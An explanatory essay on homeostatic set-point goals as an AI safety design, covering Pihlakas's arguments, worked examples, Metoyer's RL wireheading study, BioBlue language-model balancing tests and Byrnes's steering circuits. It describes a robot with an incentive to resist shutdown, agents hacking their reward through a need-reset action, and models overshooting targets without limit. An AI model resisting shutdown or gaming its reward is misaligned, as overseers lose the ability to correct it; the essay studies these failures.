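Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has argued since 2017 that AI systems would be less dangerous with set points than with goals to maximize. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* restates the argument that a goal with a range gives the agent a point at which to stop, and that going past that point is bad for the goal itself, as drinking too much water is bad for an animal. With several such goals, the agent also has less to gain from pushing any one of them to an extreme. *From homeostasis to resource sharing*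 (Pihlakas, 2024) proposes simple simulated worlds for testing whether agents can pursue such goals.

Suppose a machine has to keep a greenhouse between 18 and 24 degrees. Once it is 21 degrees inside, more heat would only push the temperature towards the upper limit. A machine built to make the greenhouse as warm as possible would have a use for every heater it could get.

But the greenhouse machine cannot be certain that the temperature will stay in range, because the heater might fail or the weather might change. If it chooses plans by their expected results, it has a reason to prepare for these risks, as Bostrom's paperclip counter has a reason to keep checking its total. Suppose it earns 100 points for a day in range and nothing otherwise. If spare heaters and fuel raised its chance of success from 95% to 99.9%, its expected score would rise from 95 points a day to 99.9.

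| Supplies | Chance of staying in range | Expected points | Gain from the last addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present supplies | 95% | 95 | |
| With spare heaters and fuel | 99.9% | 99.9 | 4.9 |
| With another round of spares | 99.99% | 99.99 | 0.09 |

If the machine loses 1 point for each round of spares, it acquires the first round and stops, but if it loses nothing, it never has a reason to stop. The set point makes extra resources much less valuable but not worthless, so the machine's restraint depends on how many points it deducts for acquiring them. It leaves fuel for someone else who needs it only if it deducts points for taking that fuel.

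The incentive is stronger over longer periods. If the risks on different days are independent, a machine with a 95% chance of getting through each day without a failure has only a 21% chance of getting through 30 days. The first round of spares raises the daily chance to 99.9% and the 30-day chance to 97%. That is a gain of about 76 percentage points over the month, compared with 4.9 for a single day.

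A designer could have the machine accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The machine would then have no reason to go beyond 95%, but it would also have no reason to prefer a modest plan to an extreme one that met the same threshold. If the easiest way to reach 95% were to build a second machine that maximized the chance of success, the first machine could do that. A safe design would also have to specify which acceptable plan to choose, for example the one that changes the least.

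Another objection is that an agent with a variable for its own survival is designed to keep itself alive, even if survival serves none of its other goals. An ordinary need, such as a need for energy, may have the same effect, depending on the details of the reward. For example, a robot's battery might repeatedly fall two units below its set point and then return to it. The robot's drive is the square of the deficit, its reward is the fall in drive, and its discount factor is 0.9. Shutdown has a value of zero because it ends all further reward.

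| | Value of staying on, just after charging | Value of staying on, when low |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is the fall in drive | −2.1 | 2.1 |
| The same, with a penalty of 10 for shutdown | −2.1, against −10 for shutdown | 2.1, against −10 for shutdown |

Without the penalty, the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown when its battery is low, because it would miss the reward for charging. Just after charging, it prefers shutdown, because it would next lose points. If each step instead brought a punishment equal to the current drive, the robot would prefer shutdown in both states, since it could only lose points by staying on. With the penalty, the robot resists shutdown in both states.

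In Yoshida and Man's simulation, the episode ended if the partner starved, yet the agent without empathy did not learn to keep its partner alive. This might be because a reward for falling drive gives an agent little incentive to prolong the episode.

Designers will probably include the penalty in a robot that has to look after itself, because a robot that prefers to be off would be of little use. Candia-Rivera describes "survival" as the purpose of the homeostatic part of the framework. A survival drive would be a final goal, so the robot would still have it after its work was done. The greenhouse machine partly avoids this problem because its set point concerns the greenhouse and not itself, but it can still have an instrumental reason to stay on while the greenhouse needs heating.

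Set points remove one reason for unlimited acquisition, which is that having more is valuable in itself. A machine still has instrumental reasons to acquire more, but set points usually weaken them, as long as acquiring more has real drawbacks for the machine and its goals do not include its own survival.

### Agents that satisfied their needs and failed their task

The safety argument also assumes that an agent learns to do what its reward favors. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, November 2026) shows that a set-point reward can fail even when the best plan is harmless. Metoyer trained agents in DoorKey, a small grid world where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, with more for a quicker solution.

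Metoyer gave the agents three needs: seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, up to a maximum of 1. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75. The agent got extra reward when the drive fell and an equivalent punishment when it rose. Over an episode, these add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so an agent can gain at most 0.75 from satisfying its needs.

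Some agents also had an action that set all three needs to zero. Using it is a form of *wireheading*, in which an agent interferes with its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal is meant to encourage. An agent that used the reset and never reached the goal could get no more than 0.75. Metoyer calculated afterward that an agent could get at least 1.46 in each of 200 sampled layouts by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal. An ideal agent would therefore have used the reset and solved the task.

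Metoyer trained 20 agents in each condition with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. An agent counted as successful if it reached the goal in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training. "Rescaling" in the table is a standard step that adjusts the size of the learning signal in each batch of experience.

| Task and setting | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
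| DoorKey, slow-growing needs, rescaling on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, slow-growing needs, rescaling off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, faster-growing needs, rescaling on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, faster-growing needs, rescaling off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, a second task with a key and a locked door | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey as a whole, 2 of 80 agents solved the task with the reset and 71 of 80 without it.

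The agents' behavior stayed close to random. They did not fixate on the reset, using it on between 6% and 27% of steps, compared with 14% by chance. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. In replays of the trained agents, their needs stayed low and they collected over 90% of the reward that needs could provide, even though they had learned very little.

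Needs helped when the agents could satisfy them only by doing the task. With rescaling on, 11 of 20 agents without needs solved DoorKey, compared with all 20 agents with slow-growing needs and 1 of 20 with the same needs and a reset.

Deducting points from the agents for each reset solved the problem. With a deduction of 0.01 points, 3 of 20 agents succeeded, and with 0.1 points, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep using the reset at the larger deduction and fail. The tests did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses Metoyer had recorded beforehand.

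Metoyer's untested explanation is that an agent acting at random will trigger the reset often enough to keep its needs low. It then has almost nothing to gain from reducing them further, and the frequent small rewards from the reset mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. The result comes from one algorithm with one main set of settings, in two simple tasks, so other learners might do better.

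Even without a reset, some agents misused their needs by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. This relieved the need to pick things up but left the other two needs near their maximum. None of the agents with slow-growing needs did this persistently, but 18 of 20 did when the needs grew about five times as fast. Even in terms of their needs, the agents Metoyer examined ended up worse off than if they had done nothing to their drive. In KeyCorridor, agents repeatedly picked up and dropped the key early in training and then stopped.

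Animals have some protection against this kind of failure. In the sham-drinking experiments, for example, the body's continuing shortage of water eventually showed that the signal from water in the mouth was false. Metoyer's agents had no body to provide such a check, so once the reset had set a need to zero, nothing showed that the agent had not really met it.

### Language models on balancing tasks

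Designers can also describe set points to a language model in words. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) did this with two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each test lasted 100 steps, and each model took it ten times. At every step, the model saw the full history of its choices and their results, then chose a number.

In the simplest test, each model had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. The model could only add to the quantity or wait, and it lost points whenever the quantity was more than 10 units from the target. Both models usually kept the quantity near the target.

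With two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, both models sometimes began well and then kept adding to one that was already too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini added more and more to the second quantity:

| Step | Amount added | Distance above the target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 35 | 35 | 418 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

By the end, the model was losing more than 100,000 points per step. In another run, it did well for about 40 steps before it started to overshoot. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku used almost no numbers except 0 and 7.

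Another test had no upper limit. The model divided up to 10 units per step between two totals. Each further unit added to a total earned less, and there was a penalty for imbalance between the two. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 onward and finished with 1,076 in one and 154 in the other. A hint in the prompt about the need for balance helped but did not prevent every failure. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models that went wrong in this way usually did not recover.

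Pihlakas and Kuriakose think this behavior resembles that of the machines in older arguments about AI risk, which maximize one thing without limit. They also offer a simpler explanation, which is that language models continue patterns, so after 20, 25, 30 and 35 a model is likely to choose 40, whatever the target is. That would explain the steady increases of five in the run above, and why some models repeated a cycle of numbers for no apparent reason. The models also received a point for every unit they added, separately from the penalties, so the test gave them something to maximize as well as something to keep in range. Repeating the test without that reward would show how much it contributed to the behavior.

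Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their examples to illustrate kinds of failure and do not report how often each occurred. Both models are far weaker than current ones. The tests show that understanding a set point and defending it for a hundred steps are different abilities, but they give little evidence of how newer models would do.

### Fixed circuits that steer a learned model

Byrnes got the idea for a different design from the salt-starved rats. In a 2020 post, he described the brain as a general learning system, mostly in the cortex, and a set of inborn circuits that steer it. The learning system builds a model of the world and proposes plans. The inborn circuits rate each plan by how good it would be for the body in its current state.

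Programmers might build an AI the same way, writing the steering circuits themselves and leaving the rest to learning. The simplest circuit would reward the machine for doing what its programmers wanted. Byrnes expected this to work unreliably, because the machine could misread what the reward was for in new situations or could sabotage the circuit. He hoped more elaborate circuits would do better. The rat was evidence that inborn circuits can direct a learner toward something it has never wanted.

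One difficulty is that evolution selected rats for leaving offspring, but the rats it produced want salt and food instead. Byrnes replied that programmers would be in the position of the genes, writing the circuits directly instead of relying on a blind process to find them. This is a fair answer to the comparison with evolution, but the programmers would still have to choose circuits whose combined effect is what they want.

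Connecting the two systems is harder still, because a learned model of the world has no labels and a fixed circuit cannot look up the entry for "salt". Each time a rat tastes salt, its brain can check its prediction of salt against the taste. An inborn circuit can therefore come to respond to a lever, which rats never encountered as the circuit evolved. A programmer could do the same for battery charge or temperature, which a machine can measure. But no sensor detects whether people are being treated well, and a circuit that relied on a substitute, such as smiles or approval, would give the machine a reason to produce the substitute. Metoyer's reset is a simple example of what can go wrong when a signal no longer matches what it stands for.

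Byrnes has since marked the 2020 post as deprecated, so it should not count as Byrnes's current account of the rats. In the 2024 essay, inborn circuits still respond to learned predictions, but most of their influence is limited to events close at hand. If that is right, such circuits would be better at steering a machine's next action than its long-term plans, and the arguments about survival and power mostly concern long-term plans. The design also assumes a brain-like learning system that nobody had built when Byrnes proposed it, and today's language models are not divided into a learner and fixed circuits that judge its plans.
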